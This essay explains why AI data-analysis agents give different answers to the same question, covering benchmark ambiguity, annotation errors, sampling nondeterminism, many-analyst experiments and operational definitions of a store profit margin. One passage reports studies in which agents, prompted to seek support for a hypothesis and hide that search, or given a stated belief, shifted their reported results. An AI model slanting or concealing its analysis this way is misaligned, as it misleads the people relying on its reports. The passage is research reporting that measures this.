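Suppose that a share *a* of a benchmark's questions have *k* equally reasonable readings, each with a different answer, and that the benchmark accepts only one. A model that calculates perfectly but picks a reading at random will on average score

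1 − *a*(1 − 1/*k*)

If 30% of the questions have two readings, this perfect calculator scores 85%. Ambiguity can also inflate a score. Suppose the reference answer to the store question is the pooled margin of all three stores, which is 15.0%. A model that picks one of the six readings at random has a one in six chance of using that definition, but a one in two chance of answering 15.0%, because three of the readings give that number.

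A wide tolerance makes such accidental matches more common. *FINCHAIN*, a benchmark for financial reasoning (Xie, Orel and colleagues, 2025), uses the same 5% tolerance as FinSheet-Bench because auditors commonly treat smaller deviations as immaterial. For the Indian fund, the reference answer is 14.72%, the return of the lower-fee version without payouts. A 5% tolerance would also accept 15.12%, the return for an investor in the higher-fee version who received payouts.

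Reference answers can also be wrong. Jin and Zhu audited two widely used text-to-SQL benchmarks, BIRD and Spider 2.0, in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (January 2026). In both benchmarks, human annotators write an SQL query for each question, and the query's result serves as the reference answer. BIRD's questions also come with notes on background knowledge. An AI agent looked for problems, and human SQL experts then checked each report and searched for similar cases. A question could have more than one problem.

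| Problem | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| The reference query doesn't match the question | 77 | 37 |
| The query reflects a misunderstanding of the database | 152 | 44 |
| The annotators relied on incorrect domain knowledge | 28 | 9 |
| The question is ambiguous or the required output is unclear | 78 | 18 |
| Questions with at least one problem | 263 of 498 (52.8%) | 76 of 121 (62.8%) |

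Many of the annotators' mistakes involve the same choices that models face. In a database of student clubs, an event can have several budget rows, but some reference queries treated each row as a whole event, which is an error of grain. Several queries about schools made an error of scope by also counting school districts. In Spider 2.0, four queries ended a period at midnight at the start of its last day, which left out nearly all of that day. One note in BIRD equated "grades 1 through 12" with a column that also included kindergarten.

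Only about 16% of all the BIRD questions and 15% of the Spider questions were ambiguous or had unclear output requirements. In seven of the 18 Spider cases, the problem was an unstated rule about removing quotation marks. Most of the faulty questions therefore had some other problem, and the headline error rates are a poor measure of how often users ask ambiguous questions. The Spider figures describe the reference queries as of August 2025, before the benchmark's team updated them that October.

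Other audits of BIRD found fewer errors. Hu and colleagues corrected 259 of the 1,534 questions in its full development set, or 17%, while *MCI-SQL* (2026) corrected 412, or 27%. Hu and colleagues' figure may be lower partly because they accepted 1,193 questions automatically when three language models agreed on the answer. This check would miss an error if the models' answers reflected the same misreading as the annotator's. Even so, Hu and colleagues' corrections raised the measured accuracy of Qwen3-Max by about 8 points and that of DeepSeek-R1 by about 7.

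Jin and Zhu tested how such errors affect rankings. They drew 100 questions at random from BIRD's development set, corrected the 48 that had problems, and reran 16 open-source agents. CHESS's accuracy rose from 62% to 81%, moving it from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. GSR dropped from fourth to thirteenth even though its accuracy rose slightly, because most of its competitors improved more.

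For 12 of the questions that CHESS gained, the auditors had changed only the reference query. On 11 of these, CHESS's original query already matched the corrected reference, so the benchmark had marked a correct answer wrong. SFT CodeS-15B's score instead fell from 56% to 52%. On two questions, it had received credit for making the same mistake as the annotators, counting duplicates that it should have removed.

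With only 100 questions, a few answers can move an agent several places in the ranking. But the sample seems to have been fairly representative, since the agents' original ranking on it had a correlation of 0.85 with their ranking on the full development set. The correlation between the rankings before and after the corrections was only 0.32, so someone who used the BIRD leaderboard to choose an agent could easily have picked the wrong one.

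### Errors on clearly worded questions

Tang, E and colleagues (2025) tried to remove ambiguity from four sets of financial questions before testing models on them in *FinanceReasoning*. They reworded 7% of the questions in the largest set and 22.5% in another, FinanceMath. One problem was the phrase "the range of", which could mean the interval from 70.18 to 81.05 or the difference, 10.87. They also corrected wrong answers, specified units, signs and decimal places, and reduced the tolerance to 0.2%.

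On FinanceMath, these changes raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 71.0% to 83.5%, even though the marking was stricter. The weaker DeepSeek-V3's score rose only from 58.5% to 59.5%, so the gap between the two models nearly doubled, from 12.5 to 24 points. Because Tang and colleagues changed the questions, answers and marking together, the effect of the rewording alone is unclear.

They then classified 80 of DeepSeek-R1's failures on the finished benchmark:

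| Type of error | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the problem | 7 | 5 | 8 | 20 |
| Used the wrong formula | 1 | 6 | 14 | 21 |
| Extracted the wrong values | 3 | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Calculated wrongly | 9 | 8 | 15 | 32 |

Half of the failures came from misunderstanding the problem or choosing the wrong formula, even though the researchers had tried to make every question clear. The share of wrong formulas rose from 5% on easy problems to 35% on hard ones. Only seven failures came from extracting the wrong values, but the questions used short, tidy tables, so this figure probably doesn't apply to large workbooks.

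The 32 calculation errors that Tang and colleagues count include mistakes with units, percentages, signs and rounding, as well as faulty arithmetic. They say all 80 failures came from runs in which the model wrote a program. But DeepSeek-R1's reported score with programs implies only 35 failures on the hard problems, fewer than the 40 in the table, while its score with written reasoning implies exactly 40. The sample therefore probably came from written reasoning, in which the model did the arithmetic itself, and running code would have prevented some of these errors.

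## Will the same request give the same number twice?

On Monday the manager asks an agent for last quarter's average profit margin and gets 15.0%. On Tuesday a colleague sends the same question with the same file and gets 21.7%. The first figure is the pooled margin, and the second is the mean of the three stores' margins.

A model can give different answers to the same request for three reasons. The software usually picks each token at random from the likely ones. The computers running the model also round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next. And if the request allows several calculations, a small change in the model's text can lead to a different calculation.

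### Temperature

The probability *p* of each possible next token depends on a score, *z*, that the model gives it and on a setting called temperature, *T*:

*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the model has written "I will calculate the" and only three tokens could come next: "pooled" with a score of 2, "mean" with 1 and "median" with 0.

| Temperature | "pooled" (leads to 15.0%) | "mean" (leads to 21.7%) | "median" (leads to 20.0%) |
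|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |
| 1 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |

Two runs have a 49% chance of starting different calculations at temperature 1, and a 23% chance at 0.5. The formula doesn't work at zero, so the software takes the token with the highest score, which in this example is always "pooled".

One token can matter this much because once the model has written "mean", it will probably write a program that averages the margins. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the example of a database query that selects only "active" customers in one run and both "active" and "pending" customers in another. They also point out that the randomness comes from an ordinary algorithm, so using the same starting number, or seed, repeats a run exactly if everything else stays the same.

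Users often can't control these settings. According to OpenRouter's *Claude 4.7 Migration Guide*, Claude Opus 4.7 ignores any temperature that a user sets.

### Differences at temperature zero

Setting the temperature to zero removes the random draw, but the output can still vary. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. In Python, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A model's scores come from a very large number of such additions.

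A server usually processes requests from several users in a batch, and the batch size can change the order in which the server adds numbers. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* identifies this as the main reason that answers vary at temperature zero. The manager's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service at the time.

These differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost tied. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured them in four small models. With bfloat16, a common way of storing numbers in 16 bits, the probability of the top token typically varied by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points. That could change a choice between 50.1% and 49.9%, but not one between 66.5% and 24.5%. With FP16, which keeps more digits, the probability varied by less than 0.1 points.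 Models that reason at length write more tokens, so they are more likely to reach a near-tie, and one early change can alter the reasoning that follows.

LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes server software that can fix this by adding numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With this software, the manager and the colleague would get the same number at temperature zero, but it could still be the wrong kind of average.

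### One analysis, 480 runs

Cui and Alexander (2026), in *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, tested repeatability on a task that a manager might give a junior analyst. They used records of 3,718 public appointments in the Canadian province of New Brunswick, in twelve CSV files for the years 2013 to 2024. They wanted to know how the rate of reappointment differed between departments and changed over time. The analysis had five steps:

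1. Combine the twelve files.
2. Mark an appointment as a reappointment if the same person has already appeared in the same position and organisation.
3. Calculate the reappointment rate for each organisation in each year.
4. Fit a straight line that relates this rate to the number of appointments.
5. Draw a chart.

Cui and Alexander gave this task to two models each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They either put all five steps in one prompt and asked for one Python program, or sent five prompts and asked for five programs. With four temperatures between 0 and 1 and ten runs of each combination, this made 6 × 2 × 4 × 10 = 480 attempts. GPT-5-mini accepts only its default temperature of 1, so all its runs used that. The models wrote their programs without seeing any results, so they couldn't use the results to correct mistakes, as an agent might.

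Nearly all the output files had the right columns and plausible values. But the numbers often differed from a human analyst's and from those of other runs with identical settings, even at temperature zero. The fitted line sloped upwards in some runs and downwards in others. In most runs the slope was too close to zero to be statistically significant, but a few runs with the single prompt could have led a reader to conclude that the relationship was real.

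Splitting the task into five prompts made failures more common because one broken program stopped all the later steps, though a user would at least notice such a failure. Gemini Flash 3 completed every run with the single prompt but none with five prompts, because it always got a file path wrong in the second step.

The slopes fell into clusters, which suggests that the runs handled the data in a few distinct ways. Cui and Alexander trace the differences to how the programs prepared the data, especially in steps 2 and 3.

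Tie-breaking was one cause. Suppose someone has two records for the same post in the same year, one already flagged as a reappointment and one not. In step 2, the program sorts the records and flags every appearance after the first. It then counts one reappointment if the unflagged record comes first, and two if the flagged record does.

How a program handles missing values can also change the result. About 1.5% of the records, or 56 appointments, don't name an organisation. A program that keeps the pandas default leaves these records out, but labelling them "Unknown" creates an extra organisation, which could add as many as twelve data points to a regression with only about 200.

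Some programs also left out files or misread the years. A missing file can affect later years too. Without the 2015 file, someone appointed in 2015 and again in 2018 may look like a newcomer in 2018.

When the models' reappointment rates differed from the human analyst's, they were almost always lower, possibly because the files begin in 2013. Someone appointed in 2010 and reappointed in 2013 appears only once, flagged as a reappointment in the original data. A program that recalculates the flags by looking for earlier appointments in the files would remove that flag, because the 2010 appointment isn't there.

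Cui and Alexander deliberately left some details of the steps open, as a manager might, and they suspect that this contributed to the spread. But they didn't test a prompt that settled every detail, so their study only suggests that open choices cause the clusters. Some of the variation must have another cause, because an instruction to combine twelve files doesn't leave open whether to skip one.

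### One word, two measures

A later experiment shows more directly how much a single open choice can matter. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, gave 150 Claude agents ten years of trading data for a large American stock fund and asked how six features of the market, including trading volume, had changed. Agents that measured volume in dollars found that it rose by 6.1% a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6% a year. Both can be true because dollar volume also rises with the share price.

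The table shows how far apart the agents' estimates were for three of the questions, measured by the range containing the middle half of the estimates, in percentage points a year.

| Question | All agents | Agents that made the same main choice | Main choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volume | 10.69 | 0.11 to 0.25 | Dollars or shares |
| Quoted spread | 0.43 | 0.003 to 0.11 | Logarithms or plain values |
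| Realized spread | 5.28 | 1.26 to 3.26 | How to weight the trades |

The choice between dollars and shares accounts for 95% of the variation in the volume estimates. Agents that made the same choice got almost the same number, although they had written their programs independently. No single choice accounted for nearly all the variation in estimates of the realized spread, a measure of what traders earn on each transaction. Specifying how to weight the trades would still leave much of the disagreement.

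The choice also depended on the model. Of 35 agents running OpenAI's Codex, 34 counted shares, compared with 60 of the 150 Claude agents. Among the Claude agents, 87% of those running Sonnet measured market efficiency one way, and every agent running Opus measured it another way. A user who changes models may therefore get a different definition without asking for one.

Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers comment on the reports. The agents revised their work, but their estimates stayed as far apart as before. After the agents saw five highly rated reports, 87% of those that had used dollars switched to shares, and 68% of those that had used shares switched to dollars. They seem to have copied the examples rather than worked out which measure suited the question.

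### Opposite conclusions from the same data

The largest of these experiments is Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, with 4,946 runs. The agents tested one hypothesis on each of three datasets:

- Football referees are more likely to give red cards to players with dark skin.
- AI assistance makes programmers take longer to finish a task.
- People who watch more television news show a closer match between their ideology and their views on policy.

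Bertran and colleagues specified exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents couldn't disagree about that. The agents still had to clean the data, handle missing values, decide which other factors to adjust for and choose a statistical model. Each run produced one main estimate and a verdict on whether the data supported the hypothesis. Another model then checked the full record of each run, and 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

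Runs that passed the check still often gave opposite conclusions. In the television study, some gave a positive effect and others a negative one. The conclusions also depended on which of four models was used, particularly in the analyses of referees and programmers.

The researchers also varied the instructions. Some agents got a neutral prompt, and others were told that the hypothesis was probably false or probably true. Two further prompts told agents to search for the analysis that best supported the hypothesis, and the stronger of these also told them not to mention the search in the report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher with the strongest prompt than with the one calling the hypothesis probably false, by 34 percentage points in the television study and 66 in the programming study. Telling agents only that the hypothesis was likely or unlikely made much less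 difference, and this is closer to what an ordinary user does when hinting at the expected answer.

### Varied methods, similar estimates

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, June 2026) reached a more reassuring result. Claude Code and Codex each analyzed the same international survey data 20 times to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. The methods varied widely, and Claude Code produced 1,058 estimates in total and Codex 359. Yet 77% of Claude Code's estimates and 61% of Codex's were statistically indistinguishable from zero, compared with 59% in a sample of human teams. With a neutral prompt, 35 of the 40 runs concluded that the data didn't support the hypothesis.

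The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Much of the variation in Bertran and colleagues' verdicts came from prompts that told agents to look for support. When Alizadeh and colleagues gave a similar instruction, Claude Code's favourable verdicts rose from 2 in 20 to 18 in 20, although its estimates hardly changed. Codex's favourable verdicts rose only from 3 to 5.

The remaining difference may come from what the researchers compared. Alizadeh and colleagues compared all the estimates from each run, about 53 on average for Claude Code, so unusual ones had little influence. Bertran and colleagues compared one main estimate per run. If the real effect is close to zero, most reasonable methods will also reach the same verdict, even when the individual estimates differ. Alizadeh and colleagues also used newer models.

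*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) provides some evidence for the explanation about single estimates. Its agents studied the same immigration question, tried 100 statistical models per run and reported one. Half of the agents had a prompt stating a pro-immigration belief, and the other half had a prompt stating the opposite. The two groups' estimates were nearly identical in the first of ten rounds. The estimates then diverged, and the gap widened further when each agent chose which result to report. The final gap was 72% as large as the gap between human researchers with opposing views. In Alizadeh and colleagues' study, by contrast, a stated belief didn't measurably change the estimates. The explanation remains tentative because no one has yet changed the model, the prompt and the number of reported estimates one at a time.

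Alizadeh and colleagues also asked the agents to reproduce 72 published figures from an earlier paper on immigration. With the original code, both agents matched all but one, which the paper itself had printed inconsistently. Without the code, Claude Code matched less than 1% exactly, and Codex at best 39%. The researchers traced the remaining errors they inspected mainly to four choices that the earlier paper had not documented. One was how to treat an income of 999,996, which in the 1996 survey meant that the person hadn't answered. Such choices changed the sample by up to about 1,000 people.

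In a similar test with the referee data, Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team, and the agents' estimates clustered around that team's result.

### Human analysts disagree too

The referee data come from a 2018 study in which Silberzahn and colleagues gave 29 research teams the same question. Twenty teams found a significant effect and nine did not. *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) reports that the teams' estimates of dark-skinned players' odds of a red card, compared with light-skinned players, ranged from 11% lower to nearly three times as high. Competent people, like models, can therefore give different answers to an open question, although one person asked twice would probably use the same method.

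Human disagreements can be harder to trace. In a 2022 study, 73 teams tested the immigration question, and the choices the organisers could identify explained only 2.6% of the variation in the results. Agents leave code that makes the cause easier to find, but their written reports aren't enough. Balaji and colleagues found choices in agents' code that the reports never mentioned.

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's Claude agents fitted a trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58% of human teams had chosen in an earlier study of 164 teams. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have favoured a trend line.

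### Why agreement doesn't show that a number is right

If the bank wants the pooled margin, 21.7% is wrong, though it may seem reliable to a manager who asks five times and gets it each time.

Two models that are each right 80% of the time can differ greatly when a question is repeated. If the first errs at random in one run out of five, it will get a question wrong five times in a row only 0.03% of the time (0.2⁵). If the second always misreads the same fifth of the questions, it will give five wrong answers to 20% of all questions. Repeating a question therefore exposes only the first model's mistakes, because its answers change between runs.

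Language models make some errors that vary between runs and others that may recur every time. *Neurodata Without Boredom* (2026) had two agents repeat the same analyses of brain data. On more than 20% of the subtasks, their grades differed between runs, sometimes from fully correct to incorrect. The agents also tended to assume a common convention when the dataset used a different one, and repeating the analysis may not reveal that mistake.

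Mehta (2026), in *Confident and Wrong*, found many repeated failures when four models each tried five times to fix each of 50 software bugs. GPT-5 submitted a fix in every run, but for 19 of the bugs all five fixes failed. Its failed fixes for the same bug resembled one another much more than fixes for different bugs did. Mehta concludes that the model was repeating one misunderstanding, though some resemblance is natural when the bug is the same.

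Consistency is still some evidence of correctness. In *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026), agents that used nearly the same sequence of tools in every run were right 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for less consistent ones. But easy questions make agents both consistent and correct, so this gap may be weak evidence about hard ones. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) examined 61 cases in which a model worked consistently on a hard question, and 52 of the answers were marked wrong. A high error rate was expected, because the study defined hard questions as those that models usually got wrong. Even so, consistent behaviour didn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones in these cases.

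Asking a different model helps only if it makes different mistakes. *Taxi* (2026) describes four models that each judged 2,737 warnings about possible security flaws in software. All four were wrong on 574 of them, compared with about 120 expected if their errors were independent. Nearly half of the 574 came from one project, where the code looked dangerous but most warnings were officially false alarms. Without that project, all four were still wrong on 309 warnings, compared with about 65 expected by chance.

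## How can a calculation be defined so that only one number follows?

The manager got 15.0% and the colleague got 21.7% from the same file because neither had specified which average to use. An operational definition, which gives the exact steps that produce the number, would have prevented this. The idea comes from physics and reached business through factory quality control.

### From physics to the factory

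According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), the Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman studied materials at pressures nearly 100 times higher than anyone before him had created, and every known pressure gauge broke down. He had to invent new ways to measure pressure, which made him ask what "pressure" meant where nobody could yet measure it. In *The Logic of Modern Physics* (1927), he answered that a concept means no more than the operations used to measure it: "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations".

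Bridgman's main example was length. People measure a table with a ruler, but they measure the distance to the Moon by timing light on a round trip. He regarded these as two concepts that strictly needed two names, and accepted a shared name only if both procedures gave the same result wherever people could use both. By that standard, the pooled margin and the mean of the stores' margins need separate names.

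Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories applied similar thinking to manufacturing. The statistician W. Edwards Deming edited his work and later taught the method to managers. According to Ministry of Testing's *Shifting software testing left with operational definitions*, John Willis has written that Bridgman's work inspired both men.

Deming (1961), in *Uncertainties in Statistical Data, and Their Relation to the Design and Management*, argued that a definition has to be operational to communicate anything. He discussed a warning, recorded by the United Nations Statistical Commission, that a random sample of farms would give the wrong number of pigs in Norway because some pigs live in towns. Deming pointed out that a complete count of the farms would miss the same pigs, so sampling wasn't the cause of the error. Someone such as the minister of agriculture first has to decide whether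 to include town pigs. West raises the same kind of question, which the manager has to answer because it can't be settled by calculation.

Deming also wrote that "there are no true values", only the results of particular procedures. Hunter's *Data is Important and You Must Confirm What the Data Actually Says* quotes Deming's later description of an operational definition as "a procedure agreed upon for translation of concept into measurement of some kind". The agreement matters as much as the procedure, because the manager and the bank will still get different margins if they each follow their own precise definition.

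*Operational Definitions*, a training module for the US Navy, uses Deming's example of a blanket labelled "50 percent wool". The label could mean that half of the blanket's area is wool, or one of its two layers, or half of the fibres throughout. The module divides a definition into a criterion, a test and a decision. For the blanket, the criterion is that the wool is evenly distributed and makes up half the weight. To test this, a technician analyses ten small squares cut from specified places, and the decision is whether the results meet the criterion. This format suits yes-or-no questions, but a ratio calculated from a table needs more rules.

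### Why philosophers objected

Most philosophers came to reject Bridgman's theory of meaning. Even a standard metre accepted worldwide wouldn't cover everything people mean by length. If a concept were nothing more than a procedure, nobody could sensibly ask whether the procedure was a good one. For example, a company could define "profit margin" as revenue divided by the number of stores. Everyone would get 150,000 from the store table, but the number wouldn't measure profit. Bridgman later admitted that his statement went too far when taken out of context.

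The objection matters less when the aim is a repeatable number. The manager needs a definition that gives the colleague and the bank the same result, even if it doesn't capture everything about profitability. Psychologists have used operational definitions this way since the 1950s, as provisional tools for their experiments. Someone still has to judge whether the pooled margin suits the purpose.

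The philosopher Carl Hempel raised a more practical objection, that if every procedure defines its own concept, science ends up with a separate concept of length or temperature for every way of measuring it. A company has the same problem on a smaller scale when each department defines margin in its own way. Each department can reproduce its own figure, but nobody can compare the figures across departments.

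### What a definition has to fix

Hu, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Asking but Missing*, give some evidence of which rules people tend to leave out. They compared programs written by three models with a benchmark's reference programs and found 2,730 differences in logic. For 39% of these, neither the question nor the accompanying information gave any clue to the choice made in the reference program. The share was 81% for boundary cases, such as missing values, searches that find nothing and division by zero.

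A full definition of the store margin covers these cases as well as the obvious ones:

| Part | Rule for the store question |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Use the Revenue and Profit columns of `stores.csv`. Profit means profit before tax. |
| Dates | The figures cover 1 July to 30 September 2026. |
| Scope | Include every store in the file, even if it closed during the quarter. |
| Grain | Each row is one store's total for the whole quarter. |
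| Formula | Divide total profit by total revenue. |
| Order of operations | Add up each column first, then divide once. |
| Missing values | If any amount is blank, stop and report it. |
| Units | Amounts are in whole dollars, and the answer is a percentage. |
| Rounding | Round only the final answer, to one decimal place, with halves rounded away from zero. |
| Cases not covered | Stop and ask the finance department, for example if a store appears twice or total revenue isn't above zero. |

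On the original table, these rules give 15.0%.

The order of operations needs its own rule because ordinary wording often leaves it unclear. *Text-to-SQL Models Make Choices Without Saying So* (Xu, Lin and Ma, 2026) gives the example of "the average rental price per day" for two films. One costs $6 for two days and the other $6 for six days. Dividing first gives daily prices of $3 and $1, which average $2.00. Averaging the prices and the rental periods first gives $6 divided by four days, or $1.50.

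The choice of how to average can affect public debate. Xu and colleagues describe an influential study that found average growth of −0.1% a year in countries with high public debt. It averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so a single year of high debt in one country counted as much as many such years in another. Correcting the data and weighting every year equally raised the figure to 2.2%, though the data corrections account for some of the difference.

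Gomm and colleagues distinguish dates that limit the data, as in "hospitals in 2024", from dates that organise the result, as in "by year". A definition of a yearly margin would need a rule for each kind.

If *r*ᵢ is the revenue of store *i* and *p*ᵢ its profit, the margin *M* as a percentage is

*M* = 100 × Σ*p*ᵢ / Σ*r*ᵢ

where both sums run over all the stores in the file. In Python, the definition becomes:

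```python
from decimal import Decimal, ROUND_HALF_UP
import pandas as pd

def pooled_margin(path):
    # Stops with an error if an amount is blank or not a whole number
    df = pd.read_csv(path, dtype={"Revenue": "int64", "Profit": "int64"})
    if df["Store"].duplicated().any():
        raise ValueError("A store appears twice")
    revenue = int(df["Revenue"].sum())
    profit = int(df["Profit"].sum())
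    if revenue <= 0:
        raise ValueError("Total revenue is not above zero")
    margin = Decimal(100 * profit) / Decimal(revenue)
    return margin.quantize(Decimal("0.1"), rounding=ROUND_HALF_UP)
```

The program avoids Python's `round` function, which would break the rounding rule. But it can't enforce every rule. The file has no date column, so the program would accept last year's figures, and it can't determine whether the bookkeeper recorded profit before or after tax. Someone has to check the year and the tax basis before running it.

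In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control*, Shewhart (1939) doubted that anyone could remove every gap of this kind. His example was a textbook's instructions for measuring the surface tension of a liquid, which he thought no amount of effort could make absolutely definite. The reader had to lower a table "carefully" and use equipment that was free from grease. Shewhart noted that to some people "free from grease" means clean enough to eat from, while a physicist may mean baked at high temperature in a vacuum. Calculations on a fixed file are easier to define precisely than physical measurements, but they inherit any vagueness in how people recorded the data.

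### Testing the definition on a second table

On the store table, two other readings of the question also give 15.0%. Both leave out West. That leaves only two stores, and the mean and median of two numbers are always equal. A table that separates all the readings therefore needs at least three stores that stayed open:

| Store | Revenue | Profit | Note |
|---|---|---|---|
| East | 100,000 | 10,000 | |
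| Hill | 200,000 | 10,000 | |
| Lake | 200,000 | 50,000 | |
| Port | 100,000 | 40,000 | Closed during the quarter |

The six readings now give six different answers:

| Calculation | All four stores | Without Port |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled margin | 18.3% | 14.0% |
| Mean of the stores' margins | 20.0% | 13.3% |
| Median of the stores' margins | 17.5% | 10.0% |

Only 18.3% is correct, and each of the other five answers shows which interpretation the model used instead. The test has to require exactly 18.3%, because the median of 17.5% would also pass under FinSheet-Bench's 5% tolerance.

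This table tests the formula and the scope but not the rule for missing values. A second test could delete Hill's profit and check that the program stops. A program that skips the blank cell would report 16.7%, which looks reasonable.

### Where to keep the definition

The simplest place to put the rules is the prompt. The manager can paste them below the question, where any model can read them. But the model still has to turn them into code, and the colleague may not have the same text. Results from Xu and colleagues suggest adding a rule to the original request rather than having a model rewrite the whole request. After a simulated user chose between two readings, adding the choice as one clause gave a share of correct calculations 8.5 to 10.5 percentage points higher than rewriting did. Rewriting usually preserved the choice but sometimes changed a formula or dropped a column from the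 output.

A shared document gives everyone the same rules, as long as people keep it up to date and the model finds the right passage. The payments manual in DABstep is one such document, and agents often failed when they had to combine several of its rules.

A spreadsheet formula removes the translation step. With revenue in column B and profit in column C, the manager could write `=SUM(C2:C4)/SUM(B2:B4)` and format the cell as a percentage. Excel will calculate it the same way every time, but the formula covers only part of the definition. If the bookkeeper adds a fourth store in row 5, the formula leaves it out. If West's profit is blank, SUM skips it but still counts West's revenue, and the margin falls to 11.1%.

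Larger organisations can use a semantic layer, a written or coded record of what their measures mean and how to compute each one. It can take several forms. *Reimagining Text-to-SQL* (Dave, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) discusses knowledge graphs, which record how things such as customers, orders and tables relate to one another, and declarative modelling languages, in which people describe tables and measures in a fixed format. LinkedIn has used a knowledge graph, and the software company Wren AI has used a declarative modelling language. Metrics frameworks such as dbt's MetricFlow let analysts define a measure once and reuse it in many queries.

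Kim, Khoeurn and Yoon (2026), in *A Semantic-Layer-Mediated Agent for Natural Language to SQL over Heterogeneous Enterprise Databases*, describe a layer that software can compile into SQL. Each database table has an entry in a text file. A simplified entry for the stores, in a similar format, could look like this:

```yaml
- name: StoreQuarter
  table: STORE_QUARTER
  dimensions:
    - name: store
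      type: varchar
      description: Name of the store, including closed stores
      expr: STORE
  measures:
    - name: revenue
      type: integer
      description: Revenue for the quarter in dollars
      expr: REVENUE
    - name: profit
      type: integer
      description: Profit before tax for the quarter in dollars
      expr: PROFIT
  metrics:
    - name: pooledMargin
      description: Total profit as a percentage of total revenue
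      expr: 100.0 * SUM(profit) / SUM(revenue)
```

A dimension is something to group or filter by, a measure is a quantity to aggregate, and a metric is a finished calculation. The model reads each `description` to find the item that fits the question, and the compiler then uses `expr`, which holds the real column name or formula. This separation is useful because company databases often have cryptic column names.

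To answer the manager, the model doesn't start by writing SQL. It writes a short request with three lists: the metrics it wants, any filters, and any dimensions to group by. If it asks for `pooledMargin` with no filter and no grouping, the compiler produces a query such as:

```sql
SELECT 100.0 * SUM(PROFIT) / SUM(REVENUE) FROM STORE_QUARTER;
```

The result is 15.0%. If the model groups by `store`, the same metric gives 20%, 10% and 35%. The formula stays the same however the manager groups the data, so the model can no longer average the stores' margins by mistake.

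The entry is still less complete than the ten rules. It contains nothing about dates, rounding or missing values, and SQL's SUM skips blanks just as Excel's does. In Kim and colleagues' system, the compiler handles only common operations, so the model uses its output as building blocks and writes the final SQL itself, where it can introduce new errors. Some failures happened simply because nobody had described a column that the question needed or recorded how two tables were related.

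### When a full definition is too much

Writing ten rules to define one percentage is a lot of work. Bridgman expected the habit of demanding definitions to make people "universally unpopular" with their friends, and it would probably also annoy a manager who wants a quick figure before a meeting.

Gomm and colleagues give a better reason not to specify everything. They cite the information scientist Nicholas Belkin, who argued in 1980 that people can't state exactly what information they need, because the need comes from a gap in their knowledge. A manager who doesn't know that the pooled margin and the mean margin can differ can't write a rule that chooses between them, even when asked for a complete definition at the start.

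People also rely on shared conventions when they talk. The philosopher Paul Grice observed that cooperative speakers give enough information but not too much. A listener who heard "the highest mountain" and asked which part of the world was meant would seem obtuse. Commoncog, a business website that follows Deming in recommending operational definitions, concedes that they may matter less for page views, because its author uses the analytics tool's own definition.

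A full definition is therefore most worthwhile for a number that people will calculate repeatedly, compare over time or use in a contract. The bank's margin meets all three conditions. For a one-off question, it makes more sense to settle only the choices that change the answer. The store table has no blank cells, so the rule for missing values makes no difference this quarter, but the kind of average changes the result by almost seven percentage points. The user may not know which choices matter, however, so the model has to find them.

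### Asking, stating an assumption or giving several answers

A model that notices a question has more than one reading can ask the user which one they mean, pick one and state its assumption, or give a labelled answer for each. Xu and colleagues summarise how three commercial products behave. Snowflake's Cortex Analyst rejects questions it classifies as ambiguous. Databricks' Genie asks for clarification where the people who set it up have told it to, and Microsoft's Fabric data agent depends on similar instructions. When these products answer, they use one reading and state it.

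Stating an assumption takes almost none of the user's time, but current models do it unreliably. Xu and colleagues tested two Claude models (Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 5.5) and two GPT-6 models (Sol and Luna) on 204 choices about how to calculate something. For each choice, they wrote one request that left it open and two otherwise identical requests that each specified a different reading. They prompted the models to state any assumption that the request didn't settle and to write SQL for other readings.

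Even with that instruction, the models mentioned the open choice in only 38% to 70% of cases, depending on the model. On the question about daily rental prices, all four divided first. Sonnet and Luna mentioned the choice, and only Sonnet also calculated the other average.

Models that missed a reading of the open request computed it correctly in 72% to 94% of cases when asked for it directly. They also rarely raised a choice that the wording had already settled, so they weren't just adding warnings to everything. The types of choice came from existing benchmark questions that models had failed, so these percentages may be lower than they would be for everyday requests.

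Asking a question lets the user decide, but only if the model asks about the right thing. Hu and colleagues had twelve models list their questions before writing a program. Answers based on the reference program improved the accuracy of all twelve, but many programs were still wrong. In the four models the researchers studied closely, the largest share of the remaining errors came from choices the models had never asked about. One model asked sensible questions about details such as ties or missing values, but didn't ask which quantity "top" referred to.

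These conditions were favourable for asking questions, because the prompt gave the models a checklist of five areas to consider and the answers always agreed with the reference program. A real manager might not know the answer, or might get tired of the questions.

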